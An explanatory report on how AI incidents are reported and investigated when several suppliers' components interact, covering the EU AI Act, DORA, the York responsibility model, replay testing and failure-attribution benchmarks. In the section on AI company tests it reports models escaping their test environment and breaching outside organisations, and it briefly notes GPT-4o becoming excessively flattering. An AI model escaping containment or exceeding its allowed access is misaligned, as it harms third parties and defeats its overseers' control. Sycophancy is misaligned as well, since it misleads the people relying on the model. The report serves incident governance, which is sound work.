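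The starting date is harder to establish than the deadlines. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, which may not take account of the July amendment. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, but Section 1 contains the rules that make a system high-risk, and Section 3 contains the deployer's duties. Until these apply, in December 2027 for systems like the call sorter, it is unclear which systems a provider would have to report on. The two organisations can write the same steps into their contract and follow them now.

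### What the Commission's draft guidance adds

The Commission had to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by November 2026. The draft is still the best indication of how the Commission reads the law.

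The Commission's most important point for human oversight is that a system can cause an incident indirectly. An output can make an incident reportable even if a person made the final decision, as long as the organisation used the system for its intended purpose or in a foreseeable way. In one of the Commission's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a condition goes unnoticed. Similarly, the sorter's developer could not avoid a report because the dispatcher had accepted the priority.

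The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours for a deployer. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations, with the necessary adjustments. A developer whose engineers work only office hours could miss that deadline over a weekend, and the ambulance service would then have to report the death and begin investigating a product whose inner workings it can't inspect. The adjustments presumably limit this to what the service can reasonably do, but Freshfields' summary of the guidance leaves this unclear.

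The Commission also says providers should not make changes that could spoil an investigation, such as updating, replacing or reconfiguring components directly involved in the incident, overwriting data, disabling the monitoring tools that investigators need, or modifying logs. Several of these are routine maintenance, and some happen automatically, so the developer needs a way to pause automatic updates and deletion for a single customer. It should test this before an incident.

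The definition of serious harm to health includes new or longer hospital stays and temporary impairment, so it could produce a lot of reports. With typed notes, the sorter misses about 365 life-threatening calls a year in the smaller control room. If the delay lengthened the hospital stay of one patient in ten, the developer would have about 37 incidents to report every year from that room alone, even though the sorter was performing as its instructions describe. An expected error may still need to be reported, because the patient comes to the same harm and the Commission's example of the misclassified patient doesn't depend on whether the error rate was normal. The developer might argue that such an error is neither an incident nor a malfunction, so the two organisations should ask the authority for its view before they have to file.

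Sector rules can narrow the duty. If the sorter were itself a medical device under EU law, Article 73 would cover only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and the death would fall under the medical-device rules. The service should ask the developer which regime applies, because it may not be obvious from the product.

### When the provider depends on somebody else's part

The AI Act's division of work is convincing when the developer built the whole system, but less so when the customer has added a component, because the developer then has to investigate an incident it can only partly see.

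Schnurr points out that Article 73 obliges the provider to cooperate with the authorities but creates no similar duty between companies in a supply chain. A component supplier must help only as far as Article 25(4) requires, and one that has no contract with the developer, such as the transcription firm, may not have to help at all. The developer could investigate in good faith, ask for the firm's log and receive no reply.

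The parties may disagree about who the provider is. If connecting the transcripts was a substantial modification, the service is the provider and has to lead the official investigation. After a death, the developer and the service have equally strong reasons to argue that the other is the provider. If neither concedes, each could wait for the other while the ten days pass. Both should send an initial report, which takes little effort and is not an admission about the cause.

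Schnurr suggests that suppliers share information about serious incidents connected to their component, including incidents in other customers' systems. This would help a lot here. For example, a taxi company may already have complained that the same software drops short words on poor lines, which at worst sent a car to the wrong address. The service would see that as a warning about patients, but it can't learn of the complaint unless the firm passes it on.

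Schnurr also proposes a shared database of AI incidents, run by industry and modelled on those in aviation and cybersecurity. He would include standard forms and safeguards for trade secrets, since existing databases depend largely on reports from users. A voluntary database would probably receive fewer reports from the companies with most to hide, so it could add to the legal duty but not replace it.

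### Financial firms report the cause themselves

The EU's financial-sector rules require the customer to report incidents, a duty the AI Act gives to the provider. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, financial firms must already report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). DORA has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025.

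Under DORA, the financial firm sends its supervisor an initial notification, an intermediate report and, once it has completed its root-cause analysis, a final report. The firm may pay somebody else to file the reports but remains fully responsible for them. Its contract with a technology supplier must require the supplier to help with any incident related to the service, free of charge or at a price fixed in advance.

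| | AI Act | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who files the full report | Provider | Financial firm, usually the customer |
| Who investigates the cause | Provider | Financial firm |
| What the other party must do | The deployer informs the provider and the authorities | The supplier assists under its contract |
| First deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware |

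DORA's approach suits a system with several suppliers. The bank chose all of them, has a contract with each and knows which customers lost access to their money. No supplier can end the inquiry by showing that its own part worked, because the bank still owes its supervisor an explanation. The fixed price also prevents a supplier from charging whatever it likes when the bank most needs help.

But the approach relies on the customer's expertise. A bank has engineers who can question a supplier's explanation, while an ambulance service may have one person who looks after the computers. DORA mostly concerns failures such as outages and intrusions. These are often easier to reconstruct than a model's judgement that a caller is not in danger, because even the developer may not know why the model gave one word so much weight.

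A sensible arrangement for the ambulance service would leave the official report with the developer, as the AI Act requires, and add a supplier's duty to assist like the one in DORA. The service would have to obtain that duty by contract, but it could then lead the inquiry into how the two products worked together without having to understand how either works internally.

DORA and the AI Act can also apply to the same event. Article 73 of the AI Act narrows the reporting duty for systems such as those that score borrowers if the provider is subject to equivalent reporting rules. A bank that built its own credit scorer would therefore report a failure under DORA, and would report under the AI Act only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. If the bank bought the scorer from a software company outside DORA, that company would, on a literal reading, still have to report every serious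 incident under Article 73. Freshfields summarises the draft guidance more simply, saying the narrower duty applies to any listed system that already falls under an equivalent law. The Commission has promised more detail on how the regimes interact.

### Benavides v. Tesla

An American case shows how hard it can be to establish the facts when the developer holds the data. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

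The car sent Tesla a record of the crash within minutes, including camera and sensor data. According to *The Washington Post*, the company later said it could not find this record. An expert for the victims' side then recovered data from the car's own computer, and Tesla located the copy on its servers. Tesla denied deliberately withholding anything.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims' side. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the amounts could still change.

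The jury decided claims about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, so its verdict doesn't establish that anybody hid the data. It assigned the driver the larger share of the blame. The case matters here because the victims' side needed an expert who could read the car's computer to get the evidence. If the wreck had gone to a scrapyard, nobody outside Tesla could have checked whether a record existed. Early investigators had to judge the crash without that data, and the driver's admission that he was reaching for his phone made him easy to blame.

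If the developer of the call sorter runs it on its own servers, the ambulance service is in a weaker position than the victims' side was, because it has no wreck to examine. A daily copy of every proposal, stored on the service's own machines, would give an investigator something to compare with the developer's account. The service should start making that copy before anything goes wrong, because after a death it would need the developer to cooperate when the developer may soon be a defendant.

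### AI companies whose tests reached outside systems

In several incidents in 2026, the developer controlled the system, held most of the evidence and had arranged the test in which the system failed. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the events publicly and to the EU's AI Office.

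Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. In late August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside organisations that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. OpenAI received most of the blame, and a US senator opened an inquiry into the company.

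Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In November, Uuk reported that the European Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents.

Neither company could easily blame a customer, because no customer was involved. But AI companies also hire contractors to run tests, and a contractor may control the test environment while the developer controls the model. Each would then have its own part to examine and a reason to examine the other's more closely. The organisation that suffered the intrusion would have no contract with either, so the developer and the contractor should agree before the test who will contact it.

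In the Hugging Face case, control of the system, access to the evidence and responsibility for assembling the system all favoured OpenAI as the lead investigator. The only argument against it was OpenAI's self-interest. Outside reports partly addressed that concern, but only because OpenAI gave the outside investigators access. A company that had found something worse might have been less willing to do so, which is a good reason to require such access.

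Article 73 would not normally apply to these incidents, because it concerns high-risk systems. The Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, but the Commission's draft guidance does not cover that duty. Herbosch considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

### The York model of responsibility

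Once investigators know what happened, they still have to work out who failed at which task. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) offer a method for this, developed at the University of York for AI systems whose failure can injure people. It diagrams the four senses of responsibility (causal, role, legal and moral) that Porter and colleagues distinguish.

The diagram has three kinds of element. Actors are people, organisations or AI systems. Occurrences are decisions, actions or omissions, marked with an asterisk if they belong to an AI system. Resources are things that one actor produces and another uses, such as a warning or a set of training data. Lines between the elements show who is responsible for an occurrence and in which sense, who uses which resource, and who is subordinate to whom.

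A team of experts first lists the actors, tasks and resources involved in daily use, then traces these back to the development tasks behind them and draws the relationships among them. The team checks each task against a list of guidewords, a method engineers have long used to search for faults in industrial plants. The York guidewords for tasks are "insufficient", "misassigned", "overloaded", "duplicated or in conflict", "missing", "early or late", and "incorrect". The team can do this before an accident to find tasks assigned to nobody, or afterwards to see where tasks failed.

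Ryan and colleagues apply the method to Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. In their diagram for before the crash, the automated driving system has the task of warning of a collision and the safety driver has the task of intervening. In the version for after the crash, the warning is "late" and Uber's risk analysis is "insufficient". Four of the eight findings in their table are failures by Uber, and no court tested the company's liability for any of them. The safety driver, however, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Ryan and colleagues call an operator in this position a "liability sink", which is much the same idea as Elish's moral crumple zone.

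For the death in the invented example, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Occurrence | Who had the task | Guideword | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the call* | The speech-to-text software | Incorrect | It dropped "not" on a poor line |
| Warning customers about poor lines | The transcription firm | Missing | It knew of the weakness and told nobody |
| Proposing a priority* | The sorter | Incorrect | It relied on a single word |
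| Making the sorter ask for confirmation | Nobody | Missing | The developer had designed the sorter for typed notes |
| Testing the combination | The ambulance service | Insufficient | It tested 200 calls when it needed about 760 |
| Checking the priority | The dispatcher | Overloaded | He had a bad line, an anxious caller and a plausible proposal |

The dispatcher, like the software and the sorter, is one of the causes of the death, since he could have asked the woman to repeat herself. He may have to account for that, but the same poor line misled both him and the software, and three organisations had missed a chance to protect him from it. The service's managers have less excuse if they knew that the test was too small and approved the software anyway, since they had much longer to decide than his few seconds.

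The row without an owner is probably the most useful. Investigators who checked whether each organisation had done its own job might never find a task that nobody had been assigned. If the parties had used the guidewords before connecting the products, they could have found the same gap while the man was still alive.

The method relies heavily on judgement, and Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that its criteria for moral responsibility may be highly subjective and need more work. For example, they treat Uber's weak risk analysis as a cause of the crash but hesitate to call it a moral failing, because people at the company worked under pressure and felt discouraged from raising concerns. That is fair to an engineer who feared for her job, but it seems too generous to the company, which created some of that pressure itself.

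There is also little evidence that the method prevents accidents. The researchers already knew the official findings on Tempe when they drew that diagram. They also applied the method to a tool they were still developing, which predicts complications of diabetes, and found some missing tasks. But several of their remedies gave the doctor more to check during the consultation, which could overload the doctor and create another liability sink. The ambulance service would be tempted to do the same after the death. It could tell dispatchers to read every transcript before accepting a priority and then close the investigation, though the extra reading would leave the next dispatcher even less time to listen to the caller.

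## Tracing the cause across several suppliers' components

When a system contains parts from several suppliers, a malfunction may come from one part or from how two parts interact. To find out which, investigators have to rerun the parts in different combinations, but no single organisation holds everything they need.

After the death in the invented ambulance service, an investigator compares the crews' records for the smaller control room with the sorter's original proposals and finds that the sorter missed 45 of 180 life-threatening calls in the previous nine days. At its usual rate it would have missed about nine, so one transcript without the word "not" can't explain the increase.

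The rise began on the day the developer raised the sorter's alarm setting from 50 to 60 to reduce false alarms. The sorter gives every call a danger score from 0 to 100, and the alarm setting is the score at which it alerts the dispatcher and proposes the top priority. (The alarm that warns the supervisor of a long gap between top-priority proposals is a separate tool.) The timing suggests that the developer's change caused the rise, but the developer says it tested the new setting on typed notes and found almost no difference.

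### Six steps, and who holds what they need

1. Freeze the versions and logs. Each supplier does this for its own product, and the service does it for the recordings, the transcripts and the dispatchers' screens.
2. Rebuild the sequence of events. The investigator needs one timeline for the call and another for every recent update or change of setting. The service knows when the call came in and when the ambulance arrived. The transcription firm and the developer hold the times in between and their own update records.
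3. Reproduce the fault. The service supplies the recordings, but only the suppliers can make the old versions available.
4. Replace one component at a time, starting from the combination that worked. The service has the typed notes from before the change, and the developer can restore the old alarm setting.
5. Test the combinations. The service is the only party with a contract for both products.
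6. Ask why the people overseeing the system did not catch the fault. The service holds the shift plans, the training records and the reviewer's notes. The developer knows how it configured the screen and the drift monitor.

Investigators will be tempted to start with the last step, because the dispatcher is in the building and can answer questions the same day. If his answers seem to explain the death, they may never examine the other five steps.

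To reproduce the fatal error, the investigator first plays the recording of that call through the transcription software 20 times. The software drops the word "not" 14 times. Under either alarm setting, the sorter proposes the top priority when the transcript includes the word and the lowest when it doesn't. The new setting therefore played no part in this death, and most of the other misses must have a different cause.

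### The replay test

A replay test reruns stored inputs through the system, changing one component at a time, to see which change alters the output. The service replays the 200 life-threatening calls from its earlier test of the transcription software.

| Life-threatening calls found, out of 200 (invented figures) | Old alarm setting | New alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Typed notes | 190 | 188 |
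| Transcripts | 186 | 150 |

The sorter finds 4 fewer calls when only the transcription software changes and 2 fewer when only the setting changes. If these losses added up, it would find 190 − 4 − 2 = 184 calls with both changes. It finds 150, so the other 34 misses come from the combination. The approximate 95% confidence interval for that number is 23 to 45, so chance is not a reasonable explanation. Neither supplier's own test would show these misses, because each supplier tests its change without the other's.

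The developer's log of danger scores shows the cause. With typed notes, only 2 of the 190 calls scored between 50 and 59. The extra words in the transcripts lowered the scores. Most emergencies still reached 50, but 36 now scored between 50 and 59, high enough for the old setting to catch but too low for the new one. The service could show that the combination failed without seeing any scores, but it needed the developer's help to find out why.

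The same four results can support opposite accusations. Adding the transcription software to the original system loses only 4 calls, but going back to typed notes in the failing system recovers 38. Adding the new setting to the original system loses 2 calls, but removing it from the failing system recovers 36. Each supplier can truthfully quote the small number for its own change and the large number for the other's, so anyone judging between them should insist on seeing all four results.

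*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that looks for causes by changing one step of an AI agent's run and running it again. It can share the credit between interacting steps with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a part's effect over every order in which somebody could have added the parts. For the invented case, this gives

transcription software: (4 + 38) ÷ 2 = 21 calls

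alarm setting: (2 + 36) ÷ 2 = 19 calls

The two shares add up to the full loss of 40 and might be a fair way to divide the cost of the repair. But they don't show that 34 of the 40 misses required both changes, or which organisation could have prevented them.

Two changes require four runs of the 200 calls. Five changes would require 32, which is feasible if replaying a call takes only computer time. If somebody has to check the results by hand, the service could test the original system, each change alone and each pair, which takes 16 runs. It would miss a fault that occurs only with three changes at once.

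Changes can have unexpected effects in combination, even when one company made all of them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that OpenAI concluded several changes had looked beneficial individually but might have contributed to the problem together. If the cause was hard for OpenAI to find, two suppliers that have never communicated are unlikely to find the cause of a problem that arises from combining their components.

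### Who should run the joint test and own its result

The ambulance service should run the joint test, as it did before connecting the software, because only it has the recordings, the outcomes and both products. Neither supplier has much reason to run the test, since each one's own results look fine. The contract should count a new setting as an update that requires another test, because the developer may otherwise consider the change too minor to announce.

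The developer should test the sorter with a supplier's transcription software if the combination is common. If 50 ambulance services use it, the developer could test it once for all of them, probably with better tools. The service would still need its own test, because the developer's recordings wouldn't include the valley's word for chest pain or calls over the service's own telephone lines. A service without engineers could pay a laboratory to run the test, as long as the laboratory reports to the service.

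The service should also own the result. It must be free to show all four numbers to both suppliers, the authorities and other customers, so the contract should not let a supplier treat them as confidential. It must also act on them. Restoring the old alarm setting would bring the sorter back to 186 calls out of 200, and going back to typed notes would bring it to 188. The test is too small to show which is better, so the service should make whichever change is faster that evening. The developer can later test new settings on transcripts and choose one.

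### Why nobody noticed for nine days

At five misses a day, a dispatcher in the smaller control room saw about five misses every eight shifts, rather than one. Each dispatcher saw only a few and had no reason to think that colleagues were also seeing more.

The reviewer was still checking a random tenth of the unflagged calls and would have found four or five misses in the nine days, instead of the usual one. Suppose the reviewer recorded each miss correctly but had no instructions to count them. A rule to phone the supervisor after three misses in any calendar week would have a roughly two-in-three chance of revealing a problem of this size in its first full week, and would cause about two false alarms a year.

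The drift monitor needed 38 confirmed outcomes but had received only 18, because the crews had been returning 2 a day instead of 20. The rest were in the patient records, where the investigator later found them. The most useful correction is therefore to get the outcomes to the monitor.

### What an investigator needs from each party

Ezell and colleagues group the causes of an agent's failure into three types. System factors come from how the agent was built, including its training, standing instructions and the code connecting its model to other software. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act, though Ezell and colleagues stress that the term does not imply a human-like mind. In the invented case, the new alarm setting is a system factor and the wordy transcript is a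 contextual one.

Investigators need three kinds of information to test such explanations. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting some of it in the incident report and keeping the rest for investigators who ask.

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Parts that are not sensitive, or a version with personal details removed | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, any written reasoning by the model, times and identifiers | The developer or deployer that runs each component |
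| System documents and access | The exact version, public documents and run settings such as random seeds | Records of training, tests and changes; for severe incidents, access to the same version | Mainly the developer; the deployer for its own changes |
| Information about tools | Each tool's name, version and functions | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, any errors and the tool's state before and after | Whoever gave the agent the tool; users for their own accounts, permissions and installed software |

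The call sorter is simpler than an agent, but the list still works for it if the transcription software counts as a tool.

A model's written reasoning can be revealing, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match how the model reached its answer. An investigator should treat the reasoning as a lead to check by replay.

They also list obstacles that good record-keeping won't remove. There is no secure, shared system for reporting sensitive details, regulators may lack the expertise to analyse them, and companies may write down less because they are unsure how those records will affect their liability. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) likewise describes AI incident analysis as a young field.

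### How well researchers and models can name the faulty agent

Reading long logs takes many hours, so researchers have tried using language models to read them. Most of this work concerns multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide a task. For example, one agent might search the web while another writes code.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 such systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers. They looked for the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

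OpenAI's GPT-4o then searched the logs for the same agents and steps. It either read each log all at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it identified the step less often on average than random guessing would have.

Later studies used newer models, harder cases or better records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supplied each agent's inputs as well as its outputs, and let one method rerun the system. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 long failed runs, in which a median of 48 steps followed the decisive error. *CatchBench* (2026) compared 11 models as judges of failed runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng,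 Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Who&When again, with some of the newest models.

| Benchmark and source | Best result for the agent or role | Best result for the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Zhang and colleagues, May 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026 | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| CatchBench, *CatchBench*, August 2026 | Not compared here | 45.2%; up to 50% in repeated runs with later models |
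| Who&When, automatically generated systems, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026 | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted system, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026 | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The benchmarks differ too much for the table to show a steady trend, but results on Who&When have clearly improved. On the hand-crafted system, the best of the three original methods found the step in 8.8% of cases. The new figures for that system seem to come from just 28 failures, so 39.3% would be 11 correct answers. Even the best models choose the wrong step in about half of cases or more.

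One of the methods tested by Chen and colleagues found the right step in 17% of cases when given only the agents' outputs, and in 30% when also given the inputs and a description of the system. They also estimate that in at least 21% of the original Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the outputs alone. The ambulance service therefore needs to record each component's inputs as well as its outputs.

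### Whether there is one right answer

These scores assume that each failure has one correct explanation. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to label 289 runs independently, and the experts disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. They argue that models perform better than earlier benchmarks suggest, because several answers from the same model often match the range of expert opinion. A range of possible explanations could help a developer decide what to improve, but it is less useful to an organisation deciding who should be held responsible for a death.

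Models also disagree with each other about the cause of a failure. To label 1,496 failed runs, *ReCast* (2026) asked three strong models for the root cause of each. All three agreed on 766 runs, and people had to settle 384 by hand.

A high score can also come from labels that usually name the last step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step, without reading the log, matched the labels they tested 67% to 96% of the time. This method did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, but they could confirm such a step in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing the task, so there was no single wrong action to find.

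In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test whether a diagnosis leads to a repair, so they don't need human labels. They restore a simulated online shop to its state before the step that the diagnosis identifies, replace one action and let the agent continue five times. They then subtract the success rate of five control runs, in which the agent repeats its original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although its lead over the others was not statistically reliable. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

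Five models were also tested on supervising runs as they happened. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures afterwards but the weakest at preventing them. A customer that buys a tool to investigate failures should not assume it will also be a good monitor.

In the invented case, the answer depends heavily on the definition. For at least 24 of the 50 calls that the sorter missed with both changes, restoring either the typed notes or the old alarm setting would have let it catch the call. Under Zhang and Yin's rule, the transcription software is responsible for those calls because it acts first. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failure to a later checker if it should have caught a recoverable error. Applying their rule to people would mean blaming the dispatcher. The rule may be useful for deciding which software component to improve, but using it to assign responsibility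 would make the dispatcher a moral crumple zone by definition.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers could extend the usual answer, which names one agent and one step, to cover several interacting causes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes a small start by separating the point where an error entered from the point where a correction would have prevented the failure. For now, the ambulance service could use a model to suggest which calls and components to examine first, but it should base its conclusions on the replay test. The benchmarks are also designed for one investigator who has the whole log, which is rarely the case when several companies supply the parts.

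### What Anthropic's customers noticed first

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and early September 2025. All three were in the company's own computing infrastructure, which makes this a simpler case than one with several suppliers, but resolving them still took weeks.

On 5 August, Anthropic began sending 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how the company distributed traffic raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third came from an error in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. Anthropic had removed an old workaround because it thought it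 had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had also been hiding the compiler error.

Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation and opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations had not shown the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults affected different platforms at different rates, so one customer could see bad answers while another saw nothing unusual.

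Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The company says this protected users but kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults. The developer of the call sorter would have the same difficulty with emergency calls, so the two organisations should agree how to share records before anything goes wrong.

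This is the company's own account of its mistakes, and it may leave out things an outsider would have found. But the company has little reason to invent the fact that users noticed the problem before its tests detected it. Anthropic has since promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems its customers use, and says it also needs continuous reports from users. So for the ambulance service, a complaint with a call number, a time and a copy of the output is useful evidence even if the developer's tests show nothing wrong.

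Customers should also keep testing after a supplier announces a repair. On 12 September, Anthropic said in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had deployed measures against each fault and saw no ongoing problems. According to the later account, the rollout of the fix for the misdirected requests finished on Anthropic's own platform on 16 September and on Amazon's by 18 September.

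### When a replay is impossible or misleading

Some systems give different outputs for the same input. Anthropic reports that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next because of the compiler error, and that turning on debugging tools could change the result. One replay that works therefore proves very little. If a fault appears in 1 of 10 runs, an investigator needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since the chance in n runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

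The investigator also has to replay the unchanged system several times to see how much its results vary. Suppose the original combination of notes and old setting finds between 187 and 193 of the 200 calls in repeated runs. The losses of 4 and 2 calls could then be ordinary variation, but the fall to 150 could not. Canale and Soulis's runs with the original action serve the same purpose.

A replay may also differ from the original event in conditions nobody recorded, such as full memory or a slow connection. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) separates this problem from finding the cause, and first examines which reconstructed runs are faithful enough to analyse.

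If a supplier has updated its software without notice and deleted the old version, nobody can repeat the original test. The ambulance service can partly protect itself by saving what passes between the components. With the transcripts from its 200 test calls, it can run the sorter again without the old transcription software, but it would still need the old version of the sorter. If the developer built the sorter on another company's model, and that company has since withdrawn the model, even the developer could not provide the old version.

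Missing logs are worse because nobody can recreate them later. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally kept nothing. These agreements protect confidential data, but a customer that signs one may never learn why something went wrong unless it keeps its own records. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs will help with high-risk systems once it applies, but each party will have to keep only the logs it controls.

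Sometimes it makes sense to act without proof of the cause. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler error on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The ambulance service could do the same with the alarm setting, since restoring the old value takes little effort and is easy to undo. The service should then report that the cause remains unproven, list the explanations still consistent with the evidence, and name the missing records and who could have kept them.
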